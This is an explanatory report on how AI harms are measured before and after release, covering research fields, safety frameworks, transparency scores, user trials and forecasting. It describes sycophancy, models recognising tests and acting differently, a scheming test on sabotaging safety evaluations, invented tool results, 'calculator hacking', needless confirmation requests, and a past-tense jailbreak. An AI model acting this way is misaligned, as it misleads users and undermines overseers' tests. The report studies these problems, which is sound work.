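| Attacks on the model | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

An automated metric is a score that a computer can calculate without asking anyone, such as the share of harmful requests a model refuses. A researcher can run thousands of such tests in an afternoon, while a study of real users takes months and may need data that only the company has. This could explain why evidence from deployed systems is scarce even in ethics research, which is not limited to catastrophic risks. Based on Silva's percentages, about 220 of the 6,408 safety and ethics papers (3.4%) used such evidence.

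The results for safety research depend heavily on Silva's definition, which covers the alignment and security of highly capable AI and the prevention of misuse and catastrophe. Silva put discrimination and most privacy research under ethics, and the truthfulness of deployed models under reliability, a separate class. A paper on chatbots that invent medical facts could therefore be in neither column of the table. Silva found that only 27% of the papers classified as safety research in another study, which used a broader definition, met the narrower one.

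The sorting was fairly reliable in the initial screening, where a second language model agreed on 98% of decisions about which papers to keep. It was less reliable in judging whether safety or ethics was a central aim of a paper. The second model agreed on 85% of those decisions, but many of the agreements could have happened by chance. One of the preprint's two authors then reviewed the disagreements alone.

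Researchers who work under the heading of ethics do pay attention to everyday harm. Harm to people or social groups appeared in the abstracts of 78% of the ethics papers, compared with 11% of the safety papers. Safety research grew from 0.5% of the papers these conferences accepted in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Over the same period, the number of ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213, and their share stayed between about 5% and 7%. These figures are evidence against the idea that safety research simply crowded out ethics research, though they can't show what people would have studied otherwise.

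The division between the fields can leave safety researchers unaware of harm that safety measures cause. Silva cites papers showing that filters for toxic language, and training meant to make models safer, can harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English, but these findings were published as ethics research. Only eight safety papers mention race, as expected when Silva's definitions assign most work on social bias to ethics. A separate check of the wording of abstracts, regardless of how the papers were classified, gives stronger evidence. Of 254 papers with a focus on race, only three described the racial harm in the language of safety.

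### What frontier safety frameworks cover

Companies' written policies divide up harm in a similar way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a frontier safety framework, which specifies the safeguards the developer commits to if tests show that a model has reached a set level of a dangerous capability.

Silva, drawing on other researchers' comparisons, writes that these policies focus on weapons of mass destruction, hacking, and the loss of human control over AI. Most have no threshold for discrimination. Flattery, poor medical advice and replies that make a distressed person feel worse also fall outside these three areas.

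Companies deal with these harms through ordinary product policy, which includes usage rules, system prompt instructions, and tests they choose themselves. In 2026, for example, Anthropic revised the instructions for its consumer site after seeing weaknesses in the new model. A company may hold back a product because of a bad test result, but a framework limited to weapons, hacking and loss of control doesn't require it to. OpenAI has admitted that its tests for hallucination mostly did not block a launch in 2025.

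Two companies have written broader policies. The chip maker NVIDIA's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and requires an independent ethics committee to review such cases. Cohere, which develops language models, includes harm from ordinary use as well as deliberate misuse in its policy. Frameworks can therefore cover everyday harm, though a written policy does not show how well a company follows it.

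One reasonable argument for keeping the frameworks narrow is that mistakes that can't be corrected call for more proof in advance. A company can withdraw a flattering chatbot, but not instructions for a biological weapon once they have spread. This argument holds only if the company notices everyday harm quickly, and even then, withdrawing the product doesn't help people who have already been hurt.

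Including a risk in a safety framework does not guarantee firm protection against it either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, but concluded that the frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. The institute is a critic that campaigns for stricter control of AI, but it credited Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework and a commitment to outside audits.

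A model's capabilities are also a poor guide to how the released system will respond. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the two separately in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, using models that are now out of date. They asked chemistry questions that tested potentially dangerous knowledge but were harmless enough to get past the safeguards. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70% to 75% correctly, compared with 55% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. They then rewrote the questions as requests a would-be poisoner might make. GPT-4o complied with half of these, and each of the other three models complied with fewer than 15%.

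The two OpenAI models therefore contained about the same amount of knowledge but posed different risks to the public. At the time, most developers reported tests either with safeguards or without them, but seldom both. OpenAI had reported both for o1. Anthropic had tested versions of Claude that refused less than usual but had not published matching results with safeguards, while Google had published results for Gemini 1.5 with safeguards but not without them. Bowen and colleagues called their experiment a proof of concept, and their thresholds for acceptable risk were arbitrary.

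### What companies disclose after release

Outsiders can check how a company treats everyday harm only if it publishes information about what happens after release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 kinds of information they could make public. The average score was 41. Thirty-six of the items concern use and its consequences, such as how much people use the model, what they use it for, and whether the company discloses major cases of misuse and summarises user feedback.

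The developers were most secretive about training data, computing power, how people use their models, and the models' effect on the economy. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, an article from Stanford HAI, at the university behind the index, calls the industry "systemically opaque" on these subjects. Companies were more willing to publish tests of abilities and risks, but often gave too little detail for anyone else to repeat them. Outsiders could usually learn more about the tests before a release than about what happened afterwards.

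The average fell from 58 in 2024, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because the researchers replaced many of the items and raised the standard for others (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Companies also cooperated less. The share of contacted companies that agreed to report on themselves fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, and in 2025 the researchers had to compile the information for six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic. Some of the fall in the average was real, since a few companies stopped publishing information they had disclosed before.

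Companies that mainly sell to other businesses scored much higher than those with consumer products, possibly because business customers, unlike members of the public, can ask for documents before signing a contract. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, and Midjourney, the maker of an image generator, scored 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group with an average of 36. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid ranking near the bottom but see little to gain from ranking near the top.

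Other raters can view the same company differently. The Future of Life Institute called Anthropic's transparency industry-leading because the company publishes its system prompts and its specifications of how its models should behave. These documents describe what the company wants the chatbot to do, but not how often it does something else.

Even a perfect score on the index would not show how much harm a product does, because none of the 36 items on use and its consequences covers how many users suffered harm. The items on impact cover topics such as the number of monthly users, the largest government contracts and the benefits of the model. The index also measures disclosure, so a company that monitors its users' conversations carefully but keeps the results secret gets no credit for the monitoring. The scores apply to models that newer ones have since replaced, including OpenAI's o3,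 Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that developers of the most advanced models rarely published results on standard tests of responsible AI. It also found no standardised data for tracking progress on fairness, privacy and explainability over time. According to the report, improving a model in one respect can make it worse in another. For instance, a safer model may be less accurate. A company that publishes only its best results could hide such a trade-off.

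Without data from companies, outsiders often learn of harm from the news. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). A separate tracker run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had recently averaged more than 300 incidents a month. That is about as many in a month as the database recorded in a year, so the totals depend heavily on what each source collects and counts. The increase could mean more harm per user, more users, or more journalists looking for stories. Incident counts can show that problems are getting publicity, but not how common harm is among users or conversations.

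### What the public worries about

Surveys suggest that the American public is more pessimistic about AI than experts are, at least about work. In the 2026 AI Index, 73% of American experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the job market, compared with 23% of the public. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns, and declining public trust* (2026) reports similar gaps on the economy and healthcare. Only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI, the lowest figure among the countries surveyed.

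These answers make it hard to claim that the public is simply complacent about AI. However, some of the 77% who did not give a positive answer about jobs may have expected little change or had no opinion. The question also covers only employment, and someone who fears losing a job to AI can still believe what a chatbot says about a medicine. Experts who are hopeful about jobs may also know how often chatbots get medicines wrong.

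Pessimism has not kept people from using the technology. The same AI Index found that generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Four out of five American students used AI for schoolwork. Users may have judged that the benefits outweigh the dangers, or they may not have thought about particular dangers. To find out whether the public underestimates the risk, researchers would have to survey people on how often they think chatbots give harmful answers and compare their guesses with measured rates.

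## Experiments with ordinary users

Even an accurate rate of harmful answers does not show what people do with those answers. A user has to describe the problem, understand the reply and decide whether to act on it, and a test that sends ready-made questions to a model skips all of these steps. Randomised experiments can include them. Researchers assign people to groups at random, give each group a different tool and compare the results. The groups should be alike on average in every other way, so if their results differ by more than chance would explain, the tool is probably the cause.

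### A medical trial with 1,298 people

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), a team led from the University of Oxford, asked 1,298 adults in the UK what they would do if they had the symptoms described in a written case. Three doctors wrote ten cases, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and revised each one until they agreed which of five levels of care was right, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The cases included irrelevant details about the patient's life and medical history, because real patients have to work out which details matter.

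Participants chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. Three groups each consulted a different language model: GPT-4o, Llama 3, or Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses, at most two per person.

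When the researchers gave the cases directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of responses and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of responses and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%.

The control group was better than the chatbot users at naming relevant conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of success (successes divided by failures). For example, if a third of the chatbot users' responses contained a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group's would. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a level of care. Across the trial, 43% of these choices were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

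The comparison with the control group matters most for judging a release, because people without a chatbot would still look up their symptoms somewhere. Using a chatbot made no measurable difference to how well people chose their care, but it left them with a poorer idea of what might be wrong.

The scoring may partly explain the gap between the models and their users. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, and wrong guesses carried no penalty, so a long list was more likely to be marked correct than a short one. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The gap was much smaller on the question about care, which allowed only one answer, though it was still clear for GPT-4o and Command R+.

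### How the right answers got lost

Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for the names of conditions, to see whether the models had made useful suggestions that people ignored.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full case | Named one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right care when given the full case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% (±6.2) | 64.7% |
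| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% (±6.1) | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% (±5.7) | 55.5% |

The models did worse in conversation largely because users left out information. The researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and case. In 16, the user's first message gave only part of the information needed, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's reply could be.

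The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, the model recommended calling both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency line. A few users spotted an error and steered the conversation away from it.

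Users also often failed to adopt correct suggestions. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations but in fewer than 34.5% of final answers, so users adopted a correct suggestion at most about half the time. Correct suggestions were hard to pick out because the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is hardly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

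### Why the usual tests failed to predict this

A developer would normally check a model's medical knowledge with exam questions. Bean and colleagues gave the three models 236 questions from American medical licensing exams about the conditions in their cases. The models usually passed, but their scores on questions about a condition poorly predicted how well people would do with the matching case. In several instances, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users' answers were right.

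The writer of a medical exam question has already picked out the symptoms that matter and put them into medical language. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the stage that such questions skip the "preformulation gap". Doctors deal with it by taking a history, asking the patient about symptoms and past illnesses. The paper cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis made after reading the referral letter and taking the history agreed with the final diagnosis in 66 cases. The paper proposes testing whether a model asks the key questions before it gives advice, and whether it corrects a patient's unsafe plan.

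Simulated patients did not reliably predict how real people would do at this stage, though testing with them would probably cost less. Bean and colleagues told a language model to play a patient without medical knowledge, gave it a case and had it consult one of the three models. In 300 such conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right care 57.3% of the time, well above the rates for real participants. Their choices also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case, either all ten simulated patients chose the right care or all ten chose wrongly. Their success at naming conditions was unrelated to that of real people on the same cases, and their choices of care were only weakly related.

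A likely reason is that a language model given the written case reports the symptoms more completely than a person would, and finds the advice easier to follow. Anthropic's simulated conversations about self-harm may have a similar problem. If the simulated users expressed their distress more clearly than real people do, the chatbot had an easier task than it will have with the public. The medical result does not carry over directly, however, because Anthropic graded the chatbot's replies and not the user's decisions.

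The researchers added the exam and simulation comparisons after registering their plan for the main trial, and the correlation is based on only ten cases. Even so, a developer could afford to repeat the main trial. Participants received £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total. This excludes the researchers' time and the cost of running the models, but with payments this low, it is hard to argue that testing medical advice on people before release isn't feasible.

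### Old models and invented illnesses

The participants were not ill. Someone with a real headache can notice new symptoms and answer follow-up questions that no written case anticipates, and has more reason to persist than a participant paid £2.25. But fear might make a sick person describe the problem badly, so a trial with real patients could produce better or worse results. The cases covered common conditions, and Bean and colleagues note that the results might differ for rare ones, whose symptoms fewer people would recognise.

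The trial took place between August and October 2024, and the models it used are now at least two generations out of date. The researchers connected them to a plain chat window through an API, so participants did not have the instructions, memory or other features of a commercial health product. Newer models will probably score higher on medical tests, but the researchers consider it unclear whether users would benefit or the gap between the models and their users would just grow.

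Tests of newer products have not settled this, because some again leave out the user. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version for medical questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a test with 60 cases written by clinicians, each presented in 16 variations. The system recommended less urgent care than it should have in 52% of the emergencies. A chatbot can therefore do badly even when it receives the whole case, and it might do worse with a confused user.

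But *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), another study without human participants, argues that the figure also depends on how testers ask for an answer. Its earlier title attributed the failures to the format and "not model capability". The change to "not only" allows that the models may also have real weaknesses.

People with medical training can get much more from a model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial in which 34 students with access to a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for 34 students without it. Medical students know which symptoms to mention and can recognise an implausible suggestion. But training doesn't guarantee such a gain. Bean and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors with a language model did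 only slightly better than doctors without one, and worse than the model alone. A result from one kind of user and one set of cases is therefore weak evidence about other users and cases.

### A month of talking to ChatGPT

The medical trial measured a single decision. Researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) looked for effects that build up over time in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 American adults to talk to ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for four weeks.

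The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three versions of the chatbot with three kinds of conversation. The versions were text, a neutral voice, and an engaging voice with more emotional expression. Some participants talked about anything they liked, some got a daily personal topic, such as what they were most grateful for, and others got an impersonal one, such as how history had shaped technology. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use that damages other parts of life.

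After adjustment for time spent, users of both voices, including the engaging one, were less lonely and less emotionally dependent at the end than users of text. People assigned personal topics became lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own topics. All of these differences were small. The largest coefficient was 0.11, for emotional dependence, which the questionnaire scored from 1 to 5.

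Participants were randomly assigned to a version, so these comparisons are better evidence of cause than a survey would be. But the adjustment for time spent weakens that evidence. People spent an average of 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text, so the version affected how long they talked. Adjusting for something the treatment changed can make randomly assigned groups less comparable.

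Across all the groups, participants were slightly less lonely after four weeks and spent slightly less time with other people. The study had no group without a chatbot, so it can't establish that ChatGPT caused either change. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as other possible explanations.

People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, with more problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. This correlation does not show that longer use caused these outcomes, because participants chose how long to continue beyond the five-minute minimum. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more, and adjusting for loneliness on the first day would not remove the effect of the breakup. To find out whether heavy use causes harm,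 researchers would have to assign some people to long sessions, some to short ones and others to none.

*Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, a joint summary by OpenAI and MIT Media Lab, also states that the link is not causal. It adds that a separate analysis of ChatGPT conversations found that intense emotional use was rare and concentrated in a small group, so the trial's averages may reveal little about the people most affected.

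The study also included little heavy use. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, hardly more than the minimum, and even the heaviest user averaged only 28. At 28 minutes a day, the 300 hours of conversation in the case that Jain and colleagues cite would take almost two years. The findings are therefore weak evidence about people who spend whole evenings with a chatbot. They also don't cover children, whom the researchers excluded.

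### What flattering advice does to judgement

Sycophancy may need much less time to have an effect. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first tested 11 models from 2025 or earlier and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did on average. One set of questions came from an internet forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models still sided with the writer in 51% of them.

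After testing only models, the researchers ran three randomised experiments with 2,405 Americans to see whether flattering replies affected people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel from the forum and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or criticised it. In the other, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had set up one version of the chatbot to approve and another to disapprove, and checked that the flattering version approved about as often as leading commercial models. Participants then rated how much they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

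| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right, flattering v critical replies | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like style | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The effect was smallest in the most realistic setting, the live chat, where willingness to repair the relationship differed by about half a point on a seven-point scale. This suggests that experiments with imagined situations can exaggerate how much a chatbot sways people, perhaps because people know more about their own quarrels and hold firmer views on them. Half a point is still a notable effect after one short conversation, since people may consult a chatbot about every argument.

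Neither a colder style nor a label saying that the advice came from AI significantly reduced the effect. Participants trusted advice less when they believed it came from AI, but it influenced them about as much. A warning label might therefore make users more sceptical of chatbots in general without protecting them from flattery.

Participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and, in the live chat, were 13% more willing to use the flattering chatbot again. User ratings would therefore favour the flattering version, and user approval helped a sycophantic update reach ChatGPT in April 2025.

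The study compared a flattering chatbot with a critical one but had no neutral group, so its results can't separate the effect of flattery from that of criticism. If the critical chatbot made people apologetic, the flattering one could look harmful without having changed anyone's mind. A neutral group would have been hard to create, because the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

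It is also unclear whether the people in the live chat were in the wrong. The researchers had deliberately asked for ambiguous and fairly low-stakes conflicts, as Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explained in a preprint of the same name. Some participants may have done nothing wrong, in which case the flattering chatbot was right and the critical one made them feel guilty for no reason. The imagined quarrels avoid this problem because many forum users had judged the writer to be at fault.

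All three experiments measured what people said straight afterwards and did not check whether they later apologised. In an analysis of letters that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering ones. Writing a letter is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, but the researchers describe this analysis as exploratory.

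### Novices in a biology laboratory

In the medical trial, people got much less help from a model than expected from its test scores. The same gap could protect the public when a user wants to do something dangerous. Language models outperform experts on some written biology tests, which has raised fears that they could help an amateur make a biological weapon.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether written knowledge translates into practical ability. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to attempt a series of tasks relevant to biosecurity. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the automatic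 filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know each participant's group.

Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. At the completion rate observed in the internet group, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds only about 36% of the time. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 40.4% with the models and 18.8% without, and the outside experts and skilled forecasters they surveyed expected 27% and 12%. Both sets of predictions were too high for both groups.

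Other measurements suggest that the models helped somewhat. The group with models had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further before giving up or running out of time. An analysis that combined the tasks estimated that people with models were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, but the plausible range, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes both moderate hindrance and considerable help. The researchers added this analysis after the original comparison proved too imprecise, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

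Hong and colleagues offer several explanations for the modest benefit. Beginners may not spot a wrong answer or ask a better question, as an expert can. The models made errors that participants had trouble correcting. Practical skills are also difficult to learn from text, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Over the eight weeks, people with access to the models came to see them as less helpful, while people without access became more convinced that the models would have helped them.

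Beginners gained much more when the task was done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On many of the tests, novices with a model came close to the model's own score or beat it, unlike the patients in the medical trial. People seem to make less use of a model's ability when they have to contribute more themselves, whether by describing symptoms that nobody has written down or by working with their hands.

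The laboratory trial is reasonable evidence that in mid-2025 a model's high score on a biology test exaggerated what a typical beginner could do with its help. The trial can't rule out danger from an experienced scientist, a team with more time, or a newer model, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case.

A model-only test thus tends to understate the risk when people come to harm because they fail to get help the model could give, as when a patient leaves out an important symptom. It tends to overstate the risk when a user would have to complete a difficult task to harm others. Counting sycophantic replies measures how often people are exposed to flattery, but only an experiment with people can measure how much it changes their judgement.

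## Safety tests before release compared with real conversations after it

Experiments can measure how a bad reply affects people, but a developer about to release a model also needs to know how often ordinary users will get one. The usual safety tests are poorly suited to estimating this. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), identifies three weaknesses: the tests cover too few situations, their prompts do not resemble what most users write, and models can sometimes tell they are being tested and behave differently.

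### The evaluation gap

Developers choose many test prompts because they are likely to make a model fail. These prompts help to find weaknesses, but they are a poor guide to how common failures will be after release. In OpenAI's tests with difficult prompts, GPT-5.4 gave unsafe replies to 21% of the prompts about harassment and 6.7% of those about sexual content. After release, however, OpenAI's automated graders flagged more ChatGPT replies for sexual content (110 of every 100,000) than for harassment (63 of every 100,000).

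The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how a model performs in tests before release and how it behaves in real use. In one study it cites, researchers trained models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as more reliable models on standard tests. The report concludes from this that some harms appear only in use. But the researchers found these errors in an experiment, and developers could run the same experiment before release.

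The report also cites a medical study in which models with strong test scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions. It adds that putting a harmful request in the past tense has bypassed some models' safety training.

Drug companies face a similar problem. They test a product in stages before they sell it, but *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) notes that they can hardly anticipate unexpected side effects or the unapproved uses for which doctors will prescribe a drug, especially in groups that few trials have included. The paper concludes that testing before release has to go together with monitoring afterwards.

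### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use. Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways for GPT-5.2. They gave complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was a test. The other two measures used automated monitors to search the reasoning GPT-5.2 writes before replying, one for statements that its behaviour was being tested and the other for any reasoning about how people would oversee or score it.

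| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentioned a test of behaviour | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming against developers | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a programming test | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME, a mathematics competition | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

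Most tests were recognizable by obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations that the detector mistook for tests were mostly from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

Almost all of the 26.80% in the table comes from one scheming test, about sabotaging safety evaluations, which supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 conversations. GPT-5.2 mentioned being in a test in 44% of those 6,000 conversations. It never mentioned this in several of the other scheming tests.

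Other companies' models can recognise tests too. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research programme LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, asked 12 models to classify 746 records of tests and real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 50%. The scores ranged from 76% to 89%, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors. However, the researchers asked the models directly, and a model that can recognise a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested.

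It is less clear how much this ability distorts results. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic made Claude Sonnet 4.5 less likely to say it was in a test. The altered model was more likely to misbehave in some scenarios designed to tempt it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites conflicting results from experiments that added statements about being tested to a model's reasoning or removed them. In one, this changed how often the model acted covertly, but in another, on open-weight models, it had little or no effect on their answers.

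*SayDo* (2026), a safety test for models that control robots, has similarly mixed results. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it did not. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, since the tasks that looked most like tests may also have been easier to handle safely. In one case the model reasoned that it was in a simulation and that refusing might be the correct behaviour, then followed the instruction anyway.

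According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to judge whether one leading model behaved as intended, because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the results were unreliable. Evaluation awareness is probably a smaller problem when testing for errors of knowledge, since a model that does not know the right dose of a medicine cannot supply it just by recognising a test.

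### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI's alternative, deployment simulation, uses messages that people wrote for their own purposes. For example, to predict how GPT-5.4 will behave, the company takes a random sample of recent conversations between users and GPT-5.2, removes identifying details, and cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages. GPT-5.4 then writes the next reply.

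An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers write grading instructions for each kind they want to count, old or new. The grader in this study was the model GPT-5 Thinking. If it flags 20 replies in 100,000, the forecast is 20 per 100,000. After release, the researchers apply the same instructions to real GPT-5.4 conversations and compare the two rates.

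With simulated conversations, testers don't have to imagine what users might ask, and the model has few clues that it is being tested. A detector classified 5.12% of the simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones.

Williams and colleagues tried the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, held from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, including hate, help with self-harm, and replies that reinforced a user's delusions or encouraged dependence on the chatbot. The other nine mostly concerned dishonesty, such as a model claiming to have finished a task when it had not.

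### What the forecasts got right

Before a launch, a developer wants to know at least whether each known problem will become more or less common. For nine kinds of forbidden content, OpenAI could compare how well its simulation and its difficult prompts predicted this. It had collected the difficult prompts from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Three changes of model produced 27 changes in rate, 13 of them by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of those 13, and the difficult prompts correctly predicted seven.

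The difference is large, but it comes from few cases. In five of them the simulation was right and the difficult prompts were wrong, and all five concerned extremism or help with violent crime. Three of the five concerned extremism, for which the difficult prompts produced no unsafe replies from any model and so predicted no change. Extremism also appeared in fewer than 5 per 100,000 replies in real use, so a few flagged replies could change its rate considerably. When the smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

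Among the large changes, the simulation predicted the wrong direction only for sexual content. It predicted that the rate would fall from 56 to 38 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but the real rate rose from 53 to 89. Tests with difficult prompts had also predicted a fall.

Replaying conversations can also reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. GPT-5.1 introduced a habit that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browser to do a sum while behaving as though it had searched for information. The researchers report that their audit of a simulated release would have found the habit before launch. That is encouraging, but it is one fairly common fault that they already knew about when they ran the audit. An audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers had assumed that the audit would notice any fault that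 occurred at least ten times in the sample.

### Where the forecasts failed

Across categories, the predicted rates closely followed the real ones, and most were within a factor of two to five. However, some kinds of misbehaviour are more than a hundred times as common as others, so even a crude forecast would rank the categories roughly correctly. A harder test is to compare the simulation with the assumption that a new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did better than this assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better.

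| Flagged replies per 100,000 | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting facts the model's reasoning suggests are false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
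| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusions, mania or paranoia | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that false statements about tools would triple. But it also predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, and the real rate was 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form. The error on emotional dependence is more worrying for users. The simulation predicted a slight fall, but the rate rose to two and a half times its previous level, so a company watching for this problem would have been falsely reassured. Overall, the forecast was too low in 12 of the 20 categories.

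The method did best when behaviour changed a lot. It predicted the real rate better than the previous model's rate did in eight of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. This limits the method's usefulness, because a developer does not know before release which rates will change.

To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay conversations that users had held with GPT-5.4 itself. The users' messages came from the right period and the right model, so any difference from the real rate had to come mainly from the artificial setting. The setting caused the largest errors. The researchers estimate that with a perfect copy of the production system, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI had used different software to generate the simulated replies and has since addressed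 this, so later forecasts may be better.

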